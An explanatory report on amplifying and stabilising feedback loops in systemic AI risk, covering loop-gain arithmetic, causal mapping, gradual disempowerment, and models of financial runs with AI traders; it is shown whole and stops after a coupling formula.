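# Amplifying and stabilising feedback loops in systemic AI risk, and how institutions can shift the balance

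## What feedback loops and systemic risk are

Systemic AI risk is the risk that many AI systems, firms and institutions, each acting sensibly on its own, together cause a whole market, information system or sector to fail. Whether they do depends largely on feedback loops, in which a change to one thing has effects that then change that thing again. Suppose many banks and funds let AI systems manage their bonds, and bad news lowers bond prices by two per cent. If most of the systems buy because the price is now below their estimate of what the bonds are worth, the price recovers. If most of them sell to limit losses, the price falls further and triggers more sales, so a small loss becomes a large one even though no system has malfunctioned.

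In the keynote speech *AI and Financial Stability*, the economist Danielsson (2025) reduced a bank's options at the onset of a crisis to two, running or staying. If the shock is not too serious, the best course is to absorb it and even trade against it. The VoxEU column *AI financial crises* applies this argument to AI, which it says may either raise systemic risk or stabilise the system, depending on how severe the event is, how the parties respond to one another and what objectives people have given the AI. The column also predicts that stress that once unfolded over days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours.

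Central banks now treat these risks as a current concern. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). About 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its latest Financial Stability Report had cited AI as a salient risk, but they were worried about cyberattacks and the financing of AI companies, so the figure does not measure concern about feedback loops. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported Barr's concerns that traders might rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data, and that AI agents, which act on a customer's behalf, might move deposits faster than banks can respond. Two days after the speech, the European Central Bank published a study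 on the same subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026).

### The failure of a system and the failure of a model

Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance spreads until a whole system stops working. The idea comes from finance. *Systemic Risk*, by the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces this wording to a report that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20. The standard example is the crisis of 2007–2009. At its height, panic made market participants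 unwilling to engage in even routine transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023).

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects several definitions of systemic risk, which differ in emphasis. Kaufman and Scott contrast the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. Schwarcz describes one event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Helbing stresses that the failures depend on one another, rather than happening independently and adding up.

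If one lender's AI model misjudges borrowers, the lender loses money and may fail, but other lenders take on its customers and credit still flows. The same error becomes systemic if hundreds of lenders use the model. This is an example of monoculture, in which many parties rely on the same model, data or supplier and so make the same mistakes together. The error can also become systemic if the first lender's losses force it to sell assets that other lenders hold. Monoculture is not itself a feedback loop, because a shared fault can hit everyone at once without the effects feeding back into the cause. But it affects loops by making the parties react in the same way, so that reactions that would have cancelled out add up instead.

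*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines systemic risks as those that come from the way AI systems interact with one another and with markets, democratic institutions and social networks, even when every system works exactly as its designers intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) starts with a misbehaving system that could affect a large part of society, but focuses on risks that emerge when many agents communicate.

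The EU's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has them. Hacker and colleagues object that this may miss small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while including large models that few institutions depend on. Their own scheme covers simultaneous failures of several models and failures of models built into platforms and institutions. Their objection is strong when applied to feedback loops, because a loop is a property of the connections between parties and can't be identified by examining one model, however capable.

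### Amplifying and stabilising loops

Feedback occurs when the effect of a cause "comes back to influence the original cause" (Ford, 2019, *A system dynamics glossary*). An amplifying loop, also called a reinforcing or positive loop, is a circle of causes that pushes a change further in the same direction. A stabilising loop, also called a balancing or negative loop, counteracts the change.

Each link in a loop has a sign, which is plus if the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first and minus if it moves in the opposite direction. The loop amplifies if the product of the signs is positive and stabilises if it is negative. In the bond market, a lower price leads to more selling (minus), and more selling leads to a lower price (minus), so the loop amplifies. If the AI systems buy more when the price falls (minus), their buying raises the price (plus), so the loop stabilises.

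The words "positive" and "negative" describe a loop's direction, not its merit. SERC's *Fostering Feedback Loop Thinking*, teaching material from a US science-education centre, has students sort stories in which loops of both kinds turn out well or badly. When confidence returns after a crisis, each lender's willingness to lend encourages the next, which is an amplifying loop that most people would welcome. Stabilising loops can defeat a reform. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to check every AI recommendation, the queue of unchecked cases grows, and the doctors check each one more hastily. The queue shrinks again, but the doctors no longer give cases the scrutiny the rule was meant to secure. Ford's glossary lists this pattern as policy resistance.

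Amplifying loops among people or firms often arise from strategic complementarity, in which one party's action makes the same action more attractive to others. Bank runs are the textbook example. A bank cannot pay everyone at once, so a depositor who would gladly leave money in the bank has good reason to withdraw it once others are doing so, even if nobody is mistaken or badly informed.

Most real systems contain both kinds of loop. A loop, or a kind of loop, is dominant when it determines how the whole system behaves, and dominance can shift from one loop to another. For example, growth that starts fast and then levels off typically comes from an amplifying loop losing dominance to a stabilising one.

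### How much of a change comes back

Loop gain, written g, is how much of a change returns after one trip round the loop. Let the first fall in the bond price be one unit, and let the selling that follows lower the price by another g units. That second fall brings about a third, of g × g, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for any g between −1 and 1.

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the shock, and a gain of 0.9 makes it ten times as large. With a gain of −0.5, the rounds alternate in direction (1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 and so on), and the price ends up two thirds of a unit lower. At a gain of 1, each round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each round adds more, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

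Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derived the same formula for the climate, but calls g the feedback factor and uses "gain" for the whole multiplier, 1/(1 − g). In this report's terms, Roe points out that an amplifying loop with a gain below 1 enlarges a shock only to a finite size, although people often assume that every amplifying loop runs away. Even when the gain is above 1, growth in a real system eventually stops because of some process that the formula leaves out, such as sellers running out of things to sell.

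The multiplier rises faster as the gain approaches 1. It goes from 2 to 2.5 when the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but from 10 to 20 when the gain rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Measuring a market's gain to within 0.05 would be remarkably precise, yet a supervisor who measured a gain of 0.9 with that precision would know only that the multiplier is between about 7 and 20.

When several loops act on the same shock, their combined effect comes from adding their gains, not their multipliers, as Roe shows. A loop with g = 1/3 would enlarge a shock by half on its own, and one with g = 1/2 would double it. Together they make it six times as large, because each works on what the other has already enlarged. The same addition shows how monoculture can amplify a shock. If ten firms trade a bond and each firm's selling feeds back 0.09 of any fall in its price, the total gain is 0.9 and the fall grows tenfold.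 If two of the ten buy instead, the gain drops to 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, and the fall little more than doubles.

If the gain is below −1, each round reverses the one before and exceeds it, so the price swings more and more widely. Roe's formula treats even very strong negative feedback as damping, but it compares an old resting point with a new one and assumes the system reaches the new one, which markets that react in rounds may not do. The gain can also change with the size of the shock. If banks absorb small losses but pull back when losses are large, as Danielsson's account suggests, the same market can have a negative gain on an ordinary day and a gain above 1 on a day of large losses. Data from a long calm period would not reveal the higher gain.

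### When the correction comes late

Delay is the time between a change and the response to it. Because of delay, a stabilising loop can destabilise. Let x(t) be the distance of a price from its normal level in period t, and let some correction, by traders or by an authority, push against that distance with strength k after a delay of d periods:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

In this example, k = 1.2, so the correction overshoots by a fifth. The price is at its normal level until a one-unit disturbance in period 0.

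| Period | Immediate correction (d = 0) | One period late (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.01 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −2.55 |

If the correction acts without delay, it removes the disturbance almost at once. Delaying the same correction by one period causes growing swings, because it keeps counteracting a deviation that has already passed.

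*The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the exact limit, which earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis had established. The disturbance dies out only if k is above zero and below 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). This upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period, about 0.62 with two periods, and about 0.15 with ten. A weaker correction can therefore work when a stronger one would fail. For example, with k = 0.5 and a delay of one period, the disturbance shrinks to a sixteenth of its size by period 8.

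The delay in this formula is measured in trips round the loop, not hours. If AI shortens each trip from a day to an hour while the authority still needs a day to act, d rises from 1 to 24 and the limit for k falls from 1 to about 0.06. Almost any strong response by the authority will now be mistimed, even though it acts as quickly as before. The model is far simpler than a market, where corrections can also be made in advance, but it explains why speed alone is a concern.

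### What an institution can alter

Five things follow from this arithmetic that an institution can change.

1. The sign of a link. Reversing one link turns an amplifying loop into a stabilising one, as when a rule or a payment gives some firms a reason to buy in a falling market.
2. The strength of a link. A buffer is a reserve of capital, time, testing or other protection that a firm must hold against losses or failures. A firm with spare capital can sell less for each unit of loss, which lowers the gain.
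3. The delay. An institution can speed up the correction or slow down the loop that needs correcting. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set line, does the latter.
4. The coupling between parties, meaning how strongly one party's action affects the others and how alike their reactions are. Limits on reliance on one supplier or model work here.
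5. What can be observed. A correction responds only to what somebody measures. If half of a deviation stays hidden, the correction works at half strength, and if reports arrive once a quarter, the delay is at least that long for whatever happened just after the last one.

Supervisors, the public bodies that monitor firms and can require them to change what they do, often control these levers. Microprudential supervision aims to keep each firm sound, while macroprudential supervision addresses risks that build up across firms. These aims can conflict. A bank that sells assets after a loss makes itself safer, and a microprudential supervisor may approve, but if every bank sells, prices fall and all of them are worse off. Rules that force such sales are procyclical, meaning they strengthen booms and busts. Countercyclical rules dampen them, for instance by making banks build up capital in good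 years and letting them draw on it in bad ones. The same division applies to AI. A microprudential supervisor would test each bank's trading model and might pass them all, while a macroprudential supervisor would check how many of the models would sell on the same signal. Macroprudential supervision also looks beyond banks. The Luxembourg central bank's (BCL) *Main concepts* counts all types of intermediaries, markets and infrastructure as potentially important to the system.

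The reasoning about signs and delays applies to any loop, but the numbers are harder to obtain outside finance. Calculating a gain requires a measurable quantity and a baseline without the loop, and Roe warns that gains calculated from different baselines cannot be compared. Bond markets have prices to measure, but there is no agreed unit for the spread of a false claim from one AI system's output into another's training data, or for the erosion of checking in a hospital. The macroprudential outlook is also less common outside finance. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier legal scholarship according to which the AI Act's concepts of risk mostly concern single firms or groups of firms, not the whole system.

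## How loops are found by mapping causes

Researchers have to find a loop before they can estimate its gain. They usually do this with a causal loop diagram, in which signed arrows connect quantities that affect one another. The diagram comes from system dynamics, the study of how feedback and delay shape a system's behaviour over time. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024), which maps AI's effects on universities, follows the usual method of choosing variables from the literature and from experience, drawing the links between them, and having other experts criticise the result. The loops become visible only as the map is drawn. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that AI developers use causal mapping because other ways of identifying risks often neglect how the risks interact.

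### The method, step by step

Suppose a public agency's staff used to decide all disability benefit claims, and an AI system now decides some of them.

1. Choose the variables. Each has to be something that can rise or fall, so "the share of claims the AI decides" will do and "automation" will not. The example needs four: that share, the practice staff get, their skill, and the number of AI decisions that claimants overturn on appeal.
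2. Draw the arrows and sign them, holding everything else equal. A larger AI share means less practice for staff (minus), more practice means more skill (plus), and more skill means that managers hand fewer claims to the AI (minus). A larger AI share also means more overturned decisions (plus), which lead managers to hand over fewer claims (minus).
3. Follow each circle and count the minus signs. An even number, including zero, makes an amplifying loop and an odd number a stabilising one. The circle through practice and skill has two, so it amplifies: the less the staff do, the worse they get at it, and the more the AI does. The circle through appeals has one, so it stabilises.
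4. Mark the delays, usually with two short strokes across the arrow. Skill fades over months, and an appeal may take half a year or longer.
5. Turn the diagram into stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and the flows fill or drain it. Here the AI's share and the staff's skill are stocks. Every flow needs an equation with numbers in it, and the diagram does not supply them.

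Let a be the AI's share of claims, in percentage points above its normal level, and let s be the skill that staff have lost, on a scale where a lasting one-point rise in the share eventually costs one point of skill. Each quarter,

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.5·(a(t) − s(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.2·s(t) − c·a(t−d)

Managers hand the AI another 0.2 points of claims for each point of lost skill. Appeals take d quarters, so managers take back c points for each point by which the AI's share exceeded its normal level d quarters earlier. All these numbers are invented. Suppose a backlog leads the agency to give the AI an extra ten claims in every hundred in quarter 0.

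| Quarter | Strong appeals, two quarters late (c = 0.3, d = 2) | Weak appeals, two quarters late (c = 0.1, d = 2) | Strong appeals, six quarters late (c = 0.3, d = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 23.7 | 18.0 |

All three columns come from the same diagram. With strong appeals that arrive after two quarters, the stabilising loop dominates and the AI's share moves back towards normal. With weak appeals, the share grows and would keep growing until the agency had no claims left to hand over. The dividing line is c = 0.2, where managers take back as much as they hand over. If strong appeals arrive after six quarters, the share almost doubles before it starts to fall, and by quarter 12 the staff have lost 19 points of skill, compared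 with 3 in the first column.

Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that warnings about society's overreliance on AI tend to neglect the chain of events that leads to it. A causal map sets out this chain, so analysts can ask at which link an institution could have stepped in.

### Maps of AI in society

Most published maps of systemic AI risk stop well before step 5. One group covers structural risk, which arises from how AI and its social environment shape each other rather than from accidents or deliberate misuse. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) proposed this perspective. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, developed it into a scheme with three drivers (trust, power and incentives) that act at every level from the individual to the global. Kilian drew part of the scheme as a signed diagram.

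The diagram marks two loops, both amplifying. In the first, which concerns public information, disinformation lowers trust (minus), low trust leads governments to put out AI-made messages of their own (minus), and these messages degrade the information further (plus). In the second, which concerns power, states that distrust a rival may build untested AI into their defences, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Kilian's text also discusses journalism, civil society and legislatures, which could counteract these loops, but describes them as strained and slow. The diagram marks no stabilising loop for them, so it shows no way for the system to settle.

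Kilian does not estimate the strength of either loop. He proposes an index of structural risk with four dimensions (how fast AI spreads, how extensively firms and armed forces integrate it, what policy does, and how dependent people become) and suggests using it to set up simulations. Even a complete index would not by itself measure a loop's strength, or gain, because it would track the level of each variable, and gain depends on how much a change in one variable changes the next.

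Hacker and colleagues' four levels can help a mapper decide where to look for loops: a single model in very wide use, several models that fail together, models built into platforms, and models built into institutions. Their definition mentions feedback loops only at the platform level, where a recommendation algorithm that maximises engagement may create echo chambers, but the other levels can contain loops too. Their example for institutions is predictive policing, which can carry past bias into decisions about where to send officers. If officers then record more crime where they patrol more, and the system learns from those records, the links form a loop with no minus signs, so the bias reinforces itself.

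The third map concerns the environment. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, look beyond the electricity and water that AI consumes to the harm from building AI into farming, oil extraction and other industries. They arrange the causes on three levels. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power and weak governance, support "risk amplification mechanisms", such as rebound effects and path dependence, and these produce harms such as resource depletion.

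Marking each arrow as positive or negative shows how path dependence and rebound effects differ, even though they share a label. Path dependence is an amplifying loop, because the more an industry builds around a technology, the more it would lose by leaving. A rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by using more, need not be a loop. If AI queries become more efficient, each one takes less energy, which lowers total energy use. Each one also becomes cheaper, so people make more of them, which raises total energy use. Efficiency therefore affects energy use by two routes with opposite signs, and the stronger one determines whether the total rises or falls. A loop forms only if the extra use pays for further gains in efficiency.

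The assessment rests on a literature review and six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, two for each case study (agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management). The first author alone selected the literature, and then coded the interviews into categories from the team's own framework. This procedure can illustrate the framework but is unlikely to contradict it. Schön and colleagues state that the interviews are not meant as primary evidence.

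### A simulated pause in AI development

One group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, did go on to build a simulation. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, models how advances in AI might provoke regulation that limits them. The team began with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Half the team searched the literature for evidence for and against the stories while the other half drew them as maps. The team then converted the result into stocks and flows.

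The model has three layers: the technology and its market, the harms people perceive, and the political response. Every variable runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. Harmful incidents occur at a steady rate in the model, although real ones come at unpredictable intervals. In the main amplifying loop, each advance in AI speeds up the next. In the main stabilising loop, advances cause harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that slows further advances. Activists strengthen the link from harm to regulation, and industry lobbying weakens it. Users can change the settings to match their own beliefs.

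The main finding is that the stabilising loop is long. The path from an advance in AI to a rule has many steps, and each weakens the signal and adds delay. If five steps each passed on 70 per cent of the signal they received, only 17 per cent would reach the end. The team therefore thinks that even light transparency laws could matter if they help governments respond to incidents faster. It also argues that some step has to strengthen the signal to make up for the losses, for example if the public reacts more sharply than an incident alone would warrant.

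A smaller model by the same team gives an exact condition for stopping growth. Equations that reproduce its behaviour, with C for AI capability and L for whatever limits it, are

dC/dt = a·(C − L) and dL/dt = b·(C − L)

Capability grows at a times its lead over the limiter, and the limiter grows at b times that lead, so the gap between them grows at the rate a − b. If b is smaller than a, capability grows exponentially. If they are equal, it grows linearly, and if b is larger, it levels off. When b is twice a, capability rises by the size of the initial gap, but when b is only a tenth larger than a, it rises by ten times that gap. A small error in a or b can therefore change whether a pause seems near, distant or impossible.

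Nobody has measured a or b, and the team calls its results somewhat arbitrary because the model has so many uncertain assumptions. The team uses the simulation mainly to check its reasoning, and revises the logic whenever an outcome looks implausible. This is a sensible way to find gaps in an argument, but it means a plausible result can't count as evidence for the model. The team has not yet varied the settings systematically to see which results stay the same.

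### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

Unlike these maps, the polycrisis framework explains why a system might stay calm for years and then fail suddenly, though it covers global crises in general and not AI. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a polycrisis as causally entangled crises in several global systems that significantly damage humanity's prospects. In its model, a crisis needs both a stress and a trigger. A stress, such as rising debt, builds up over years or decades and weakens the feedback that keeps a system in its normal range. A trigger, such as a large bankruptcy, is sudden and hard to predict. The paper compares the system to a ball in a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a push that once did little can now knock the ball out.

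The arithmetic of loop gain leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an amplifying loop has a gain of 1.2 and a stabilising loop has a gain of −0.7. Their combined gain is 0.5, so a shock doubles in size and then stops growing. If stress weakens the stabilising loop to −0.3, the combined gain rises to 0.9 and the same shock grows tenfold. At −0.2 the combined gain reaches 1, and growth no longer stops by itself. An investigator would probably blame the amplifying loop afterwards, although its gain stayed at 1.2 throughout.

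Crises can spread between systems through shared stresses, domino effects, or feedback that runs from one system to another and back. Only feedback forms a loop, so *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) uses one kind of diagram to set out a chain of events along a timeline and another to show loops.

One of the loops in *Global polycrisis* is directly relevant to monoculture. Global markets encourage firms to standardise everything from financial instruments to operating systems, and standard parts are easier to connect, which encourages further standardisation. Systems with similar, tightly connected parts are especially prone to abrupt change. AI models that many firms share would fit this description. The framework can't predict when such a change will come, and *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* acknowledges that no study of stresses has yet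 predicted precisely when or where a system will tip.

### Gradual disempowerment as a claim about loops

In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known argument that AI could weaken a stabilising loop. They contend that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI capability or coordinated revolt by AI systems.

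The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. If a government neglects its citizens, they can strike or stop paying taxes. Neglect leads to more strikes (plus), more strikes reduce revenue (minus), and less revenue leaves less room for neglect (plus). Because the loop has one minus sign, it is stabilising. If AI systems do most of the work and generate most of the revenue, a strike costs the government little. The signs stay the same, but the link from strikes to revenue weakens, so the loop's gain moves towards zero. A similar change occurs when companies no longer need human workers and when AI increasingly produces culture.

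Amplifying loops between these domains would then face less resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe how economic power shapes culture and politics, and how cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. For instance, a company that grew rich by replacing workers could pay for campaigns and lobbying that make it easier to replace more. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh likewise expects damage to accumulate, as when the gains from AI go mostly to those who already have the resources to adapt.

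Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included strikes in the creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to absorb job losses, which makes a single global decline less likely.

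By "social singularity" Jedlička means a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives. This reply is strong because a correction that starts so early avoids the delay that makes so many stabilising loops fail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. If the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want, it might govern better than flawed humans and even increase people's control.

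Jedlička's examples refute the idea that people would lose power without resisting. They are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since a strike works only while the strikers' work is needed, and Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain any revolt. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can secure lasting rights while their work still gives them leverage. Neither side has measured how fast that leverage is shrinking, although indicators exist, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, which would probably fall as people lost leverage.

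### Why competent mappers disagree

Kulveit and colleagues find different loops from Jedlička in the same society, and such disagreement is common. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on the "convergence problem", in which different disciplines can each have good reasons for modelling a systemic risk in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled way to choose between the models.

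Two people mapping the benefits agency may disagree about how managers respond to falling skill. One assumes that managers give the AI more claims. The other, who has worked in an agency that takes training seriously, assumes that managers give claims back to staff for practice. The second assumption changes one link from minus to plus, which is enough to turn the amplifying loop into a stabilising one. Both assumptions are reasonable, and only observing what managers do can show which is right.

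Even a causal map that everyone accepts doesn't show how strong its loops are. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* lists this among the limits of causal mapping, which is qualitative and gives no likelihoods. Where long records exist, as in financial markets, statistical tests can estimate which loop dominates. Elsewhere, a mapper can at least state how uncertain each link is, which *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025) includes as part of the assessment.

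Maps can also go out of date because people act on them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms adapt to rules, for instance by splitting up a system so that its parts fall outside a regulated category, and that the harm then moves to places where fewer people are watching. Paz recommends mapping to find the links where a small intervention would have a large effect, then testing a rule in simulation before adopting it. The simulation's reliability depends on the numbers used, as the pause model illustrates. A precaution that takes less work is to have two teams map the same system separately and compare the results. If they disagree about an arrow's sign, and reversing it would switch a loop between amplifying and stabilising, that arrow is a good candidate to measure first.

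## Models of financial runs with AI traders

A formal model describes a causal loop with equations, which can be used to calculate when the loop dominates. In a run, the loop is strategic complementarity, meaning that each investor has more reason to withdraw as others withdraw. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Financial Stability*, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann added AI investors to a standard model of runs. In their model, the same abilities that keep AI investors from running after a small shock make a large shock worse.

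### The choice between running and staying

Many small investors have money in the same system. They all decide once, at the same time, whether to run (sell or withdraw) or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who leave exceeds the system's resilience, θ. Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has a private signal, a noisy estimate of θ that nobody else sees, and a public signal that everyone sees.

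Suppose staying invested costs an investor c and returns b if the system survives. Staying then yields b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one, while running yields zero in both cases. An investor stays only if the probability that the system survives is at least c/b. For example, if c/b is 0.5, the investor stays only if that probability is at least 50%.

That chance depends on what the others do. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, show how to calculate it when private signals are very precise. An investor on the borderline between running and staying can't tell whether most others have seen better or worse news, so they consider every share of runners from none to all equally likely. The system survives if that share is below θ, which has a probability of θ. The borderline investor is indifferent when this probability equals c/b, so the crisis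 threshold is θ = c/b, and the system survives only above it. If investors differ, the borderline beliefs still average out to the same even spread when each group is weighted by its influence on the total, a result Sákovics and Steiner call the belief constraint.

### Sharper signals and faster exits

AI may give investors more accurate private signals. This does not move the threshold, because a borderline investor still knows as little as before about how their signal compares with other people's. But investors make fewer mistakes. When signals are noisy, some investors run from a system that will survive, and some stay in one that will fail. With more accurate signals, fewer investors run when the system is above the threshold, and more run when it is below.

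Speed does move the threshold. Suppose a human's attempt to run succeeds with probability p, because the market may seize up first, while an AI investor always gets out. If µ is the share of AI investors and everyone tries to leave, the share that succeeds is (1 − µ)p + µ. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)·[(1 − µ)p + µ]

With p = 0.6, it takes these values:

| Share of AI investors (µ) | c/b = 0.5 | c/b = 0.35 |
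|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the middle column, a market without AI survives if it can withstand losing more than 30% of its investors, while an all-AI market must be able to withstand losing more than half. Slow investors stabilise the system because some of them can't get out, though this is bad for them.

The right-hand column is an added illustration. Suppose that as AI spreads, waiting also becomes cheaper, for example because emergency loans are easier to get, and c/b falls to 0.35. A market that is half AI then has a threshold of 0.28, slightly lower than the 0.30 of the original all-human market. AI therefore raises the threshold only if payoffs stay roughly the same. When half the market is AI, any c/b below 0.375 more than cancels the effect of speed.

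Sákovics and Steiner's method also allows AI and human investors to have different payoffs. Replacing a human with an AI investor then raises the threshold only if the AI's c/b is greater than p times the human's. With the numbers above, the AI's c/b would have to be greater than 0.30. An AI that manages money for a pension fund, which rarely needs cash in a hurry, could well have a lower c/b than that.

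### Small shocks and large ones

The next table separates the two effects. It gives the share of investors who get out at different levels of resilience, with c/b = 0.5 and no public signal. The standard deviations of the error in private signals, 0.3 for humans and 0.05 for AI, are invented.

| Resilience after the shock | Humans | AI signals, human speed | AI signals, AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
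| 0.7 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 1% | 98% (crisis) |
| 0.2 | 38% (crisis) | 59% (crisis) | 100% (crisis) |

Better signals alone make the market calmer in the first three rows. In the last row they complete the run, with 60% leaving, the most that can leave at human speed. Adding speed then causes a crisis in the third row, where neither of the slower markets has one.

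AI therefore absorbs shocks that leave resilience above the threshold and enlarges shocks that push it below. The effect of a shock depends on how resilient the system was beforehand. In an all-AI market with a threshold of 0.5, losing 0.2 of resilience does little harm if resilience starts at 0.8 but causes a crisis if it starts at 0.6. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) makes the same point about cyberattacks, which banks mostly contain on calm days but which could deepen a crisis already under way.

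### Signals that everyone shares

So far each level of resilience has led to one outcome, but common signals can make more than one possible. If everyone knows θ exactly, and knows that the others know it, investors can predict one another perfectly. Then, if θ lies between 0 and 1 and everyone is able to leave, "all stay" and "all run" are both stable. A run can bring down a system with a resilience of 0.9 just because everyone expects it to.

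Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, set out the exact condition, which they credit to Morris and Shin. Let σx be the noise in private signals and σz the noise in the public one. There is a single outcome, whatever the public signal turns out to be, only if

σx ≤ √(2π)·σz²

Private signals differ between investors, so investors who rely on them are harder to predict and coordinate with. If σz is 0.2, private noise can be as high as 0.10 without making self-fulfilling runs possible. If σz is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.025, and such runs become possible among the AI investors in the table above, whose private noise is 0.05.

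Angeletos and Werning show that sharper private signals can make such runs more likely if the public signal is a market price, the reverse of what this condition alone suggests. Traders with better information bet more heavily on it, so the price reveals more. In their basic model, halving the private noise cuts the noise in the price to a quarter, and the limit on private noise to a sixteenth. If private noise is 0.2 and price noise is 0.3, the limit is about 0.23, so there is one outcome. Halving private noise to 0.1 lowers the limit to about 0.014, so self-fulfilling runs become possible. Angeletos and Werning find the same effect when investors watch one another's actions instead of a price. AI systems that read markets well also trade in them, so the calming effect of better private signals may not last once prices reflect those signals.

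The common-signal argument depends on what "common" means. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that more correlated signals can make the largest possible run smaller. In its example, two depositors each receive a good, middling or bad signal about a bank. The correlation can rise because one depositor's good signal coincides less often with a bad signal for the other and more often with a middling one. A depositor with a middling signal then has more reason to think the other will stay, and so less reason to run.

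According to Basak and colleagues, the range of possible run sizes depends on how likely an investor thinks it is that others have seen the same information. As that likelihood rises, the largest possible run gets bigger and the smallest gets smaller. Monoculture among AI investors would then make outcomes more extreme in both directions, and the theory alone does not determine which outcome would occur.

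### What the model proves and what its authors infer

The formula proves that the threshold rises with the share of fast investors when payoffs are fixed and everyone chooses once. The claims that AI investors have sharper signals, more similar signals or quicker exits are assumptions about the technology, which the formula doesn't prove. The model also doesn't represent how long a run takes, so Danielsson and Uthemann's warning that a crisis could unfold in minutes instead of days is an inference from how fast AI can act. The inference is plausible, since prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the flash crash of 2010.

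Danielsson's slides describe AI engines that coordinate without communicating. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and follow. If the engines keep learning, each such episode trains them. Danielsson expects them to settle on either absorbing shocks or amplifying them, and thinks shared models make amplification more likely. That last claim is a judgement that goes beyond Basak and colleagues' result, in which similarity makes both extremes easier to reach.

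### A multiplier for correlated AI trading

The run model has no successive rounds, so it gives no loop gain. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive something close to one for ordinary trading. In their model, AI systems share an error and sell together, which lowers the price. The lower price damages the asset's real value, for instance by making credit dearer for the company behind it. The systems then retrain on the lower prices and become more pessimistic. Meng and Chen call the strength of this loop the coupling:

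r = φρβ/λ′

The multiplier on extreme losses is 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for loop gain.

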